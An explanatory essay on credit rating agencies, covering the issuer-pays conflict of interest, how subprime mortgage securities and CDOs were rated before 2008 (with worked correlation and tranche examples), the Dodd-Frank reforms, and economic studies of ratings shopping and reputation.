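# Credit Rating Agencies as Conflicted Forecasters, and What Mandatory Performance Disclosure and Liability Achieved After 2008

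## What credit ratings predict, who pays for them, and how the law changed after 2008

A credit rating agency grades how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's, Standard and Poor's (now S&P Global Ratings) and Fitch dominate the business. In 2009 they issued about 97% of the ratings from agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Their ratings have long helped determine which bonds banks, insurers and funds may hold, and the bond's seller usually pays for the rating.

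Credit rating agencies' ratings of mortgage debt failed on a large scale in 2007 and 2008. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, a general overhaul of financial regulation that also required the agencies to publish more of their track records and widened their legal liability. Both remedies assume that a rating is a forecast people can check against events, so it matters exactly what a rating means.

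### The scale

S&P's grades are AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D (default), with plus and minus signs for finer steps. Moody's uses a similar scale, written Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on. Grades of BBB- and above are "investment grade", and lower ones are "speculative grade", or junk. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines the grades loosely. An AAA borrower has an "extremely strong" capacity to pay and a BBB borrower an "adequate" one, while a B borrower can pay now but probably could not if conditions turned bad.

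None of the three agencies presents a letter rating as a fixed probability of default. S&P Global Ratings' (2009) guide to its definitions describes ratings as relative rankings, "not measures of absolute default probability". Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) contains much the same disclaimer. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) explains that default rates jump in bad years and then fall back, so an agency that tied each grade to a target rate would have to downgrade many borrowers at once and soon reverse the downgrades.

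Among companies that S&P graded B, an average of 7.28% defaulted within a year over 1981–2008, but the rate was 16.25% in 1991 and zero in 2007. On average, lower grades still had higher default rates: zero for AAA, 0.28% for BBB, 0.89% for BB, and 22.67% for the grades from CCC down to C.

But ratings can rank bonds correctly by risk even when far more of them default than investors expected. Suppose investors expect one in a thousand AAA bonds and one in fifty BBB bonds to default, but one in ten and one in three do. The ranking was correct, yet the investors still lose a lot of money. S&P's guide makes rank order the main measure of the agency's performance, usually over one year, and treats the level of defaults as secondary.

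In practice the agencies do not keep entirely to the disclaimer. S&P ties each grade to an economic downturn that a borrower with that grade should survive. For AAA the example is the Great Depression, when American output fell by 26.5% and unemployment reached 24.9%; for BBB it is a recession with output down as much as 3% and unemployment at 10%. These benchmarks are not guarantees, but they are claims about absolute risk. Moody's uses a table of "idealized" default rates in its models for some kinds of debt, so probabilities help determine some ratings even though the published letter doesn't state one. Moody's built the table in 1989 and has not revised it. It set the ten-year rates for several middle grades equal to what corporate borrowers had experienced since 1970, but set those for Aaa and Aa2 below the historical record.

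S&P also intends a letter rating to mean roughly the same thing on a company's bond as on a bond built from mortgages, but default rates in its record to 2024 differ widely between the two categories. According to S&P Global, 0.34% of AAA corporate issuers defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA issues in structured finance (bonds built from pools of other debts). The collapse of 2008 presumably accounts for much of this tenfold gap, but the AAA benchmark describes debt that can survive a collapse.

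### What counts as a default

Credit ratings are useful for studying forecasting because they can be checked against recorded defaults. Moody's counts four events as default: a missed payment of interest or principal that the borrower does not make within the contract's grace period; a bankruptcy filing or receivership that will probably interrupt payment; a government-imposed change of terms that reduces the debt; and a "distressed exchange", in which creditors receive something worth less than they were originally promised and the borrower avoids a likely default. S&P uses similar criteria for its D rating.

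Rating agencies decide which of the bonds they rate have defaulted, and some of those decisions take judgement. Nearly 60% of the 145 corporate defaults in S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default And Rating Transition Study* (2025) were distressed exchanges, where somebody at the agency has to decide that the exchange was distressed. Structured finance leaves even more room for judgement. Under Moody's rules, a structured bond that skips interest is not in default until a material amount has been missing for twelve months, or until the bond suffers a material loss of principal. If the shortfall later disappears, Moody's performance studies treat the default as if it had never happened.

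The date of a rating also matters. S&P Global Ratings reports that of the 130 borrowers that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating on 1 January, 97 were already in the CCC and C categories. Assigning a very low grade a few months before a default takes little skill. An investor who buys a ten-year bond needs the grade to be right on the day of purchase.

### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody published his first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909. For about sixty years, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. The large agencies then began charging the issuer instead, meaning the company or government selling the bond. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, date the change at Moody's to 1970 and at Standard and Poor's to 1974.

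The usual explanation for why the agencies began charging issuers instead of investors is that photocopiers made ratings almost free to copy, and the agencies feared losing sales to investors who could get them without paying. The Congressional Research Service lists three other explanations. Issuers may have become more willing to pay for proof of their financial health after the railroad Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, they increasingly needed ratings to sell to regulated institutions, and bonds backed by pools of loans were becoming more common. Photocopying and Penn Central fit the timing better than the other two. The largest expansion of the regulatory use of ratings came in 1975, after both agencies had switched, and most of the growth in pooled debt came after Moody's decision. More than one of these explanations could be true.

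Under the issuer-pays model, the public gets ratings free, and the agency gets confidential information from the borrower that subscriber-funded rivals do not see. The model also creates a conflict of interest, because an issuer that dislikes its rating can go to another agency, so an agency may inflate the rating to keep the customer. *Action Needed to Improve Rating Agency Registration Program and Performance-Related Disclosures* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, notes that fees that rise with the size of the bond issue could worsen this conflict by giving the largest issuers the most influence. The investor-pays model is now rare. In 2009, three of the ten registered agencies mainly used it, and agencies of this kind accounted for about 1% of outstanding ratings.

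### The 1975 rule and the captive customer

Regulators had relied on ratings before. From 1936, banks could not buy bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC extended the practice to its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. When brokers calculate their capital, they must mark down the securities they own by a set percentage, known as a haircut, and the SEC allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with investment-grade ratings.

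The SEC then had to decide whose ratings would count. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, it worried that a bogus firm would give AAA ratings to anyone who paid. It created a new status, the nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO), and immediately gave it to Moody's, Standard and Poor's and Fitch, but never defined the term. Other firms had to ask SEC staff for a letter promising not to object if brokers used their ratings. Four more firms gained the status between 1982 and 1992, but by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the number to the original three.

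Other lawmakers and regulators used NRSRO status in their own rules. Money market funds had to buy debt with NRSRO ratings, savings and loan associations could no longer buy junk bonds from 1989, and more than 100 state laws, by some accounts, came to refer to NRSRO ratings. Under bank capital rules, a bank holding privately issued mortgage securities needed capital of only 1.6% of their value if they were rated AA or better, compared with 4% for mortgages themselves and for lower-rated mortgage securities. No law required issuers to get an NRSRO rating, but an issuer without one lost a large share of its possible buyers, and only a handful of firms could supply one.

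Behr and colleagues used Moody's ratings of American companies to test whether a guaranteed market made the agencies careless. They compared bonds that already had a rating at the end of May 1975 with bonds that Moody's rated between July 1975 and December 1978, following both groups over the same years, to the end of 1987. At the same grade, companies in the later group defaulted more often and were more likely to fall from investment grade to junk. The gap in defaults was wider among small firms, whose failures would do less harm to an agency's reputation. The researchers found nothing similar when they moved the cut-off to other, arbitrary years, which counts against a simple drift over time.

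The result is suggestive, but it rests on one date, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully exclude the effect of something else that changed in the middle of 1975. Standard and Poor's had begun charging issuers only a year earlier, and the researchers use that gap and Moody's data to argue that the SEC's rule mattered more.

### Mortgage securities, tranches and CDOs

A mortgage security is a bond repaid from a pool of home or commercial loans. The seller cuts the pool's payments into slices, called tranches, and ranks them. The senior tranche gets its money first and loses only after the slices below it are gone. This is how a pool of risky loans can yield a bond with an AAA rating. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the operation on other debts, often on the lower tranches of many mortgage securities. With invented figures:

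```
POOL OF HOME LOANS, $100m
   senior tranche   $80m    first to be paid, last to lose
   middle tranche   $15m    loses once the junior tranche is gone
   junior tranche    $5m    last to be paid, first to lose

MIDDLE TRANCHES FROM 20 SUCH POOLS, $300m  -->  CDO
   senior tranche  $225m
   junior tranche   $75m
```

If every pool loses $10m, the junior tranches are wiped out and each middle tranche loses $5m of its $15m. The CDO owns all twenty middle tranches, so it loses $100m. Its junior tranche absorbs $75m of that, and its senior tranche loses the other $25m, or 11%, even though the pools' own senior tranches lose nothing.

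If only ten of the pools lose $10m each and the other ten lose nothing, the CDO loses $50m and its senior tranche is untouched. The senior tranche's safety therefore depends on whether the pools go bad together. To rate such bonds, the agencies estimated how likely each loan was to default and how closely defaults would be correlated, then calculated each tranche's risk. An error in the correlation estimate is hard to detect in ordinary years.

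Rating structured finance became a large part of the agencies' business. In 2006 it brought Moody's $881 million, about 43% of the firm's revenue and more than its total revenue in 2001.

### The law, 2006 to 2010

The first statute came before the mortgage failures and was a response to Enron, the energy company that the three large agencies rated investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the system of staff letters, which critics had called opaque, with registration and SEC oversight (SEC, 2007). Like American securities law generally, it relies on investors to judge for themselves once they have the facts, and it forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The three large agencies registered under it in September 2007, when mortgage delinquencies were already climbing.

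Dodd-Frank kept that structure and added to it. The provisions that matter for the later cases are these:

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 | Sets up registration for NRSROs, which must disclose their methods, conflicts of interest and performance statistics |
| Dodd-Frank, section 931 | States Congress's finding that rating is a commercial activity that deserves the same liability and oversight as auditing |
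| Section 932 | Requires internal controls and fuller published track records; creates an SEC Office of Credit Ratings to examine every NRSRO each year |
| Section 933 | Makes it easier for investors to bring fraud suits against agencies that knowingly or recklessly failed to check the facts |
| Section 939A | Tells federal agencies to take credit ratings out of their regulations |
| Section 939F | Orders an SEC study of a system in which issuers of structured debt would no longer choose their own rater |
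| Section 939G | Cancels the SEC rule that had shielded NRSROs from expert liability for ratings in a prospectus |

### Section 939A and the reliance that remains

Most of these provisions are meant to improve the rating agencies' conduct, but Section 939A is meant to reduce reliance on their ratings. It gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings, then required it to replace them with a standard of creditworthiness of its own choosing. The reasoning, which follows from the history above, is that if the law obliges buyers to use ratings, rating agencies can sell them whether or not they are accurate. The Mercatus brief had argued for this approach, saying that regulators should make each bank or insurer justify the safety of the bonds it holds and let it take advice from anyone it trusts.

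Letter grades are hard to replace in regulation because they are easy to check. An examiner can quickly see whether a fund holds a bond below the permitted grade, but people can disagree about whether a bond is "creditworthy". In 2008 the SEC proposed dropping ratings from several of its rules. It removed them from six rules and two forms, but kept them or postponed a decision in the two rules that used them to limit risk, which covered money market funds and brokers' capital. GAO doubted that SEC examiners had the skills to check compliance with the proposed replacements. Dodd-Frank then required regulators to remove ratings, but the changes took years. The SEC took ratings out of the brokers' capital rule in December 2013 and the money market fund rule in September 2015, and the federal banking regulators left them out of the new capital rules they issued in 2013.

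Section 939A binds only federal agencies. It does not apply to state law, and because the states regulate insurance in the United States, the capital an insurer must hold against a bond still depends in most cases on an NRSRO's rating. It also does not cover private contracts or the investment guidelines of pension and other funds, many of which name particular agencies. Nor does it affect the bank capital rules of other countries, many of which still use ratings under the international Basel agreements. Banks that must now form their own view of a bond may still consult its rating.

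## The mortgage securities rated AAA in 2004–2007

In the years before 2008, investment banks bought huge numbers of subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit records, and sold bonds backed by them, most with AAA ratings. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis.

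### How an agency rated a subprime mortgage security

The bank arranging the deal sent the agency a file with one line for each loan. Each line included the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score, and whether the lender had checked the borrower's income. The agency generally accepted these entries without comparing them with the lender's paperwork.

The agency then ran the file through a default model that its analysts had fitted to the records of earlier loans. For each loan, the model estimated the chance of default and the share of the debt that the lender would fail to recover by selling the house. In a hypothetical pool where 10% of the loans default and the lender loses 40% of the money on each, the pool loses 4%.

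An AAA bond has to survive conditions far worse than average, so the agency also estimated losses under bad economic conditions. Falling house prices increase losses in two ways. Borrowers who lose their jobs can't repay in full by selling if the house is worth less than the debt, and the lender recovers less when it forecloses. Standard and Poor's applied a harsher stress for each higher grade. For loans to borrowers with good credit, Moody's had a model that simulated each loan under 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average and a sharp nationwide fall had little weight. Moody's had no model built for subprime loans until late 2006.

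Losses under the AAA stress determined how much of the pool could be AAA. Suppose that 45% of the loans default in that stress and the lender loses half the money on each. The pool loses 22.5%, so the tranches below the senior one have to add up to at least 22.5% of the pool, and the other 77.5% can be AAA. If the agency had assumed that 60% of the loans default and lose 60% each, the pool would lose 36% and only 64% of it could be AAA. (Real deals also set aside spare interest to absorb losses, which allowed a somewhat larger senior tranche.)

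Banks wanted the senior tranche to be as large as possible because investors accept the lowest interest on AAA bonds. They could run the agencies' models themselves and change the mix of loans until the AAA tranche was as big as the model allowed. Modelling errors therefore did more harm than they would have with a random pool of loans, because banks had a reason to buy more of any kind of loan whose risk a model underestimated.

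### How correlation changes the senior tranche's risk

Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the pool will almost always have fewer than 13 defaults, and the chance of more than 20 is about one in 48 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump. Each loan has a 32% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%). But the chance of more than 20 defaults is over 99% in a slump and practically zero without one. The senior tranche therefore loses money about 10% of the time, which is almost five million times as often as with independent defaults.

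| Assumption about the 100 loans | Average number of defaults | Chance of more than 20 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Each defaults independently with a 5% chance | 5 | About 1 in 48 million |
| 10% chance of a slump (32% default), otherwise 2% default | 5 | About 1 in 10 |

The link between any two loans in this example is weak. The correlation between their defaults is only 0.17, and the chance that both default is about 1.06%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. An analyst looking at pairs of loans might easily think the link too small to worry about. A bigger pool doesn't help. If 10,000 loans were independent, the share that defaults would almost certainly be close to 5%. But a slump hits 10,000 loans just as it hits 100, so the senior tranche still loses money 10% of the time.

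The senior tranche's risk in this example is almost exactly the probability of the slump. An analyst who thinks a slump has a 0.1% chance will put the tranche's risk at 0.1%, however detailed the loan file is. Past default rates aren't enough to establish that probability either. If a slump has a 10% chance of happening each year, about 35% of ten-year periods will have none, and in those years analysts will see 2% of loans default, with no sign that defaults cluster.

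The models for CDOs did not usually have just two states of the economy. A common method, the Gaussian copula, gives each loan a score made of two parts, one that all the loans share and one of its own:

```
loan i defaults if   √ρ · M  +  √(1 − ρ) · Zi   <   c

M    the state of the economy, the same for every loan
Zi   the borrower's own luck, independent of everyone else's
c    a cut-off, chosen so that each loan has the right average
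     chance of default (for 5%, c = −1.645)
ρ    the correlation assumption, from 0 to 1
```

M and Zi are random draws from the bell curve. If ρ is zero, the economy drops out and the loans default independently. As ρ rises, one bad draw of M pushes more of the loans below the cut-off together. For a very large pool with an average default rate of 5%, the chance that more than 20% of the loans default depends on ρ as follows:

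| Correlation assumption (ρ) | Chance that more than 20% of loans default |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero |
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% |

Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.20 makes the senior tranche about two hundred times as risky, even though the average default rate stays at 5%. The rating therefore depends largely on the analyst's choice of ρ.

### Rating a CDO

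When the agencies rated a CDO, they generally did not analyze the underlying home loans. Analysts estimated each mortgage tranche's chance of default from its existing rating. They then made assumptions about how much investors would recover and how closely the tranches' defaults would be correlated, and calculated how large the CDO's AAA tranche could be. If the mortgage tranches' ratings were too high, that error carried over into the CDO's rating, on top of any errors in the recovery and correlation assumptions.

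Banks made CDOs because the lower tranches of mortgage securities were hard to sell, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. The argument for rating most of a CDO AAA was diversification. The tranches came from pools all over the country, so good results in one region were supposed to offset losses in another.

Suppose a CDO holds 100 middle tranches, each from a different pool of the kind just described. Each of these tranches fails if more than 10 of the 100 loans in its pool default. Given the 10% chance of a slump, each has about a 10% chance of failing. The CDO's senior tranche loses money only if more than 30 of the 100 tranches fail.

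| Assumption about the 100 tranches | Chance that the CDO's senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| They behave like 20 independent tranches, each five times as large | 0.24% |
| They come from ten regions, which have slumps independently | 1.3% |
| One slump hits the whole country | About 10% |

Each tranche has a 10% chance of failing in every row. Regional diversification reduces the risk, but even with ten independent regions the senior tranche loses money more than 1% of the time, which is far too often for a AAA rating.

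Moody's long used a shortcut called the binomial expansion technique, similar to the one in the row with 20 tranches. Analysts replaced the real bonds with a smaller number of imaginary independent ones, using fewer the more alike the real bonds were. In 2004 Moody's introduced a new model, whose estimate of the chance of defaults reaching a CDO's bonds rated Aa or higher could be 73% lower than the old model's. Thomas Priore, who ran the investment firm Institutional Credit Partners, said the effect was to create more Aaa bonds. Even if such assumptions were wrong, that would not show that the agencies chose them because issuers paid them.

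### What the agencies assumed about house prices

American house prices had not fallen steeply nationwide since the Great Depression, so the agencies had no recent example to fit their models to. The Congressional Research Service reported a widespread view that the agencies misjudged how likely a fall in prices was, how much it would raise defaults, and how much one default made others more likely. In the two-state example, these correspond to the 10%, the 32% and the assumption that the slump hits everyone together.

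A Senate subcommittee led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the agencies lacked data on how high-risk mortgages performed, particularly when house prices were flat or falling. It also found that their models took no account of mortgage fraud, lax lending or the housing bubble. A model fitted to loans that lenders had checked carefully will underestimate defaults on loans that nobody checked, even if house prices do not fall.

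Some people at the agencies could see the danger. In September 2005, Standard and Poor's published a report called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?", which asked who would suffer most if mortgage defaults surged. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, by Levin and Coburn's staff, describes emails in which senior managers and analysts at both agencies discussed the worsening loans. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the investigators that at the time he didn't think Moody's was getting the ratings of mortgage CDOs wrong, but he did think it was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right".

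Michael Kanef, a Moody's executive, said in 2007 that the agency had responded to the risk by raising its loss expectations for subprime pools, and the protection it required, by about 30% between 2003 and 2006. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, recalled that in early 2007 the agency believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection. Its chief executive, McDaniel, told the Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the 2006 loans at first performed much like subprime loans in the recessions of 2000 and 2001, and that the Aaa bonds could easily have withstood such conditions. He blamed an "unprecedented and unanticipated" deterioration in the economy.

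McDaniel's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because house prices kept rising through the 2001 recession. Subprime loans survived that rise in unemployment while borrowers in trouble could still sell or refinance, so their record gave almost no information about what would happen when borrowers couldn't. The 30% increase was also small relative to the risk. In the two-state example, defaults in a slump are more than six times the average, so adding 30% to the average would do little to protect a senior tranche, whose safety depends on defaults in the slump.

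An AAA rating is a claim that a bond will survive events that almost nobody expects, so the agencies can't excuse the ratings by pointing out that few banks, investors or regulators predicted the collapse either. They could have given a nationwide fall in house prices a few percent probability without predicting that it would happen.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also concluded that human action and inaction, rather than "computer models gone haywire", caused the crisis, and that banks and rating agencies had too often let models replace judgement. Four of its members filed dissenting views, according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

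### Downgrades and defaults

Moody's rated 42,625 residential mortgage securities Aaa from 2000 to 2007, including 9,029 in 2006. The Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, read out these figures at a hearing, according to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The 2006 total is about 36 per working day.

The mass downgrades began on 10 July 2007, when Moody's cut its ratings on $5.2 billion of subprime-backed debt and Standard and Poor's said it was considering cuts on $12 billion. Moody's began downgrading CDOs in October. On a single day in January 2008, Standard and Poor's downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Over 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured finance.

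The New York Times (2008) traced the ratings of one bond. In the summer of 2006 Goldman Sachs pooled $338 million of second mortgages to subprime borrowers. The safest tranche was worth $165 million, a little under half the pool, and both Moody's and Standard and Poor's rated it triple-A on 17 August 2006. Eight months later Moody's warned that it might downgrade the tranche. It cut the rating to Baa, the lowest investment grade, on 16 August 2007 and to junk on 4 December.

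Second mortgages are particularly risky for this kind of structure because the first lender is paid first when a house is sold, and after a fall in prices there is often nothing left for the second lender. If almost the full loan is lost on every default, even a cushion of about half the pool can run out.

In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Levin and Coburn wrote in the overview of their chapter on the agencies that Moody's and Standard and Poor's later downgraded the "vast majority" of the AAA ratings on these securities to junk. Their numbered findings are more cautious, stating that each agency rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, downgraded a "substantial number" within a year, and had cut "many" AAA ratings to junk by 2010.

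Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) reports that Standard and Poor's put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%, or about one in 850, and that around 28% of them defaulted. The actual default rate was more than 200 times the forecast.

That ratio overstates the strength of the evidence because the defaults were not independent. Thousands of CDOs failed because of one housing slump, so in some respects they amount to a single observation, and the true probability of default was not necessarily near 28%. A forecaster who gave the slump a 5% chance would have been fairly sensible, and would also have seen far more defaults than forecast.

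But one slump is still strong evidence against a forecaster who treated it as nearly impossible. Suppose an optimist gives a slump a 0.1% chance, a pessimist gives it 10%, and you start out 90% confident that the optimist is right. The slump is 100 times more likely on the pessimist's view, so once it happens you should be about 92% confident that the pessimist is right. The agencies' ratings on CDOs made sense only if something like the optimist's view was right.

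### How much investors in AAA bonds lost

A default rate counts the bonds that failed to pay in full, whether investors lost 1% or everything. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig measured the size of the losses in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), using payments through the end of 2013 on residential mortgage securities that had no government-backed guarantee. They found that average losses on the AAA bonds were small, that AAA bonds built from subprime loans did particularly well, and that a small share of the securities accounted for most of the losses. In their view, the agencies' misrating of AAA mortgage bonds was modest.

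This is compatible with the mass downgrades, because a bond can lose nearly all its protection without losing any money. Suppose a $100 million pool has an $80 million senior tranche. If 32% of the loans default and the lender recovers half the money on each, the pool loses $16 million. The lower tranches absorb the whole loss, but only $4 million of their original $20 million is left to protect the senior tranche. An agency that still rated the senior tranche AAA would be making a bad forecast. If 44% default, the pool loses $22 million and the senior tranche loses $2 million, or 2.5%. Standard and Poor's would count that as a default, since its ratings mainly concern whether a bond pays in full. Moody's ratings also take account of how much investors are likely to lose.

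The downgrades were also forecasts, made while house prices were falling and nobody knew how far they would fall. Prices later recovered, and the Federal Reserve held interest rates near zero for years, which reduced the payments on many adjustable-rate mortgages. Some bonds that the agencies cut to junk therefore repaid more than a junk rating would suggest. The agencies may have been too pessimistic in 2009 after being too optimistic in 2006.

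Even small losses are a poor result for AAA bonds, which investors buy expecting to lose nothing. In the recession that began in 2007, American output fell by about 4% and unemployment peaked at 10%. That is close to Standard and Poor's benchmark for a BBB borrower and far milder than the Great Depression, its benchmark for AAA. By that standard, the AAA bonds should have withstood the recession easily. A fairer test would give more weight to house prices, which fell by more than a quarter nationally, far more than in an ordinary recession.

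Investors could also lose money on a bond that eventually repaid in full. The downgrades pushed prices down and forced holders that could not own bonds below investment grade to sell, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. A bank that kept its bonds needed more capital against them once their ratings fell below AA. Ospina and Uhlig's payment totals do not include these costs, which fell on investors in 2007 and 2008, when many could least afford them.

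Their result also covers only mortgage securities, not the CDOs built from them, whose losses were much worse because of how CDOs are structured. The table shows the hypothetical CDO described earlier, built from the middle tranches of twenty $100 million pools, as losses increase.

| Loss on each $100m pool | Loss on the pools' own senior tranches | Loss on the CDO's senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
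| $10m | None | 11% |
| $16m | None | 64% |
| $20m | None | 100% |
| $22m | 2.5% | 100% |

If each pool loses $20 million, investors in the pools' senior tranches are repaid in full and investors in the CDO's senior tranche lose everything, even though both kinds of tranche could have been rated AAA.

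## Did payment by issuers cause the inflated ratings?

Moody's and Standard and Poor's had been charging issuers for about thirty years when they gave AAA ratings to thousands of mortgage securities and CDOs that later collapsed. The fees gave the agencies a motive to inflate ratings, but ratings can also be too high because of honest mistakes or ratings shopping, in which issuers consult several agencies and publish only the most favourable ratings. Ratings shopping makes published ratings too high even if every agency does its best.

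The remedy depends on which of these happened. Changing who pays the agencies won't fix a bad model, and suing agencies for bias won't stop issuers from choosing the highest of several honest ratings.

### Honest error

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, writing for CEPR, a European network of economists, point out that complexity alone can't explain the ratings of 2004–2007. If mortgage securities had just been hard to rate, some ratings would have been too high and others too low. Most of the wrong ratings were too high, so the agencies must have shared a mistake, such as underestimating how closely defaults would be correlated.

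The agencies could plausibly have made the same mistake, since they fitted similar models to similar data from years of rising house prices. People whom issuers didn't pay also thought a collapse was very unlikely. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, cite research on the 2003–2005 prices of a credit risk index, which implied that losses of 35% would occur about once in 763 years. That index tracked corporate debt rather than mortgages, so its prices are only indirect evidence of what traders thought about housing.

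*A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2016) estimated how much of the inflation in CDO ratings came from the choice of model. With more advanced correlation assumptions and adequate data, the amount of AAA debt the model allowed fell by 13% on average. The difference between the models' results also helped predict which AAA tranches the agencies would downgrade.

That finding doesn't settle whether the error was honest, because the agencies chose their models. An agency that expects to lose customers if it uses a stricter model has little reason to build one. Gary Witt complained that Moody's wasn't putting enough resources into CDO ratings, but that could have been due to thrift, overconfidence or a reluctance to find out whether the ratings were too high.

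### How shopping inflates honest ratings

Suppose three agencies each estimate a bond's quality. None of them is biased, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. On average each estimate is right. But if the issuer publishes only the best of the three, investors see an estimate that is too favourable by

```
3 / (2√π) × σ  ≈  0.85σ
```

on average. (*A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum of Three Independent Normals* derives this as a special case.) The best estimate is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so investors see an overestimate seven times out of eight.

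The inflation depends on how many of the estimates the issuer publishes:

| Ratings the issuer publishes | Average error in what investors see |
|---|---|
| All three | None |
| The best two of three | 0.42σ too favourable |
| Only the best of three | 0.85σ too favourable |

Shopping therefore matters most for bonds that are hard to rate. Suppose 70% of a pool could safely be AAA and three agencies each estimate that share. The most generous estimate will average about 70.8% if the estimates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and about 76.8% if the standard deviation is eight points.

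Skreta and Veldkamp use the complexity of bonds to explain why ratings went wrong in the 2000s when issuers had been paying since the 1970s. When agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, the issuer does best by publishing every rating, since more information makes investors more confident and raises the price. Above some level of complexity, the issuer gains more by hiding the less favourable ratings. An issuer who plans to do this may also design a more complex bond to get a wider range of ratings.

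Shopping inflates prices only if investors don't allow for it. An investor who knew that an issuer had approached three agencies and published one rating could subtract 0.85σ from it. In the mortgage market, investors usually couldn't see which agencies the bank had approached and dropped. According to Griffin and Tang, a bank that couldn't agree with an agency on a CDO could pay a small fee to end the contract and potentially use another agency's rating.

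The 0.85 figure also assumes that the agencies' errors are independent, which conflicts with the shared-mistake explanation. If 80% of the variance in their errors is common to all three, choosing the most favorable estimate adds only about 0.38σ. The more the agencies relied on the same wrong assumption about housing, the less issuers could gain by shopping among them.

Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), found that more than 80% of the structured finance tranches they studied had ratings from two or three agencies, which leaves limited room for issuers to shop for ratings. But tranches rated only by Standard and Poor's were more likely to be downgraded than tranches rated by Moody's or Fitch, so some shopping probably took place. They put more weight on the agencies' reliance on statistical models that left out economy-wide correlation.

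Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the shopping explanation on AAA tranches of CDOs. If agencies are honest and issuers shop, a tranche with two AAA ratings should be safer than a tranche with one, because a second agency may have refused to rate the latter AAA. But tranches that both Moody's and Standard and Poor's rated AAA defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. An agency was also more likely to raise a rating above its own model's result when its competitor's assumptions were laxer. The paper calls this behaviour "catering". It is a form of bias towards clients because the agency bends its standards, though it does so under the threat of shopping.

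### When reputation restrains an agency

Rating agencies usually answer the charge of bias by arguing that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them, so no single fee is worth a false rating. Economists have built models to find out when this argument holds.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model a market in which agencies may understate risk to attract business, issuers buy only the ratings they like, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency with bad news about a bond weighs the fee from a good rating against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails.

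Suppose, for illustration, that an agency's fee is $1 million and a scandal would cost it $200 million in future profits. If a good rating on a bad bond has a 2% chance of leading to a scandal, the expected cost is $4 million, and the agency makes more money by being honest. In a boom, when few bonds of any quality default, the chance may be only 0.2%. The expected cost is then $400,000, and the agency makes more money by inflating the rating.

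In Bolton and colleagues' model, ratings inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting or when agencies expect less damage to their reputations. Both conditions are plausible in a boom, so the model predicts that agencies will understate risk most in good times.

They also find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even if both follow the same policy on ratings. Suppose an honest agency mistakenly approves one bad bond in ten. An issuer with a bad bond has a 10% chance of getting a good rating if there is one agency, but a 19% chance if there are two. Competition between agencies helps the issuer, who is the customer, while investors bear the losses from an inflated rating.

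Bolton and colleagues propose requiring issuers to pay before they learn the rating and requiring every rating to be published. Paying up front means the agency earns the same whatever rating it gives, and compulsory publication stops the issuer from hiding bad ratings. Upfront payment alone would not be enough, since an issuer could still take its next bond to a more generous agency.

*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models reputation over many periods. In the model, some agencies always tell the truth and others are opportunists, and investors can tell them apart only by their records. An opportunist behaves honestly for a while because a good record lets it charge for future ratings. Reputation restrains it only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products, because it would lose that income if investors caught it. When complex products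 become a major source of income, an opportunist is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time.

This result undermines the agencies' defence, since they claimed to have an excellent reputation. It also fits the timing, as Moody's depended heavily on structured finance by 2006. But the model doesn't give the share of income at which a real agency would stop being honest, so Moody's accounts can't confirm the result.

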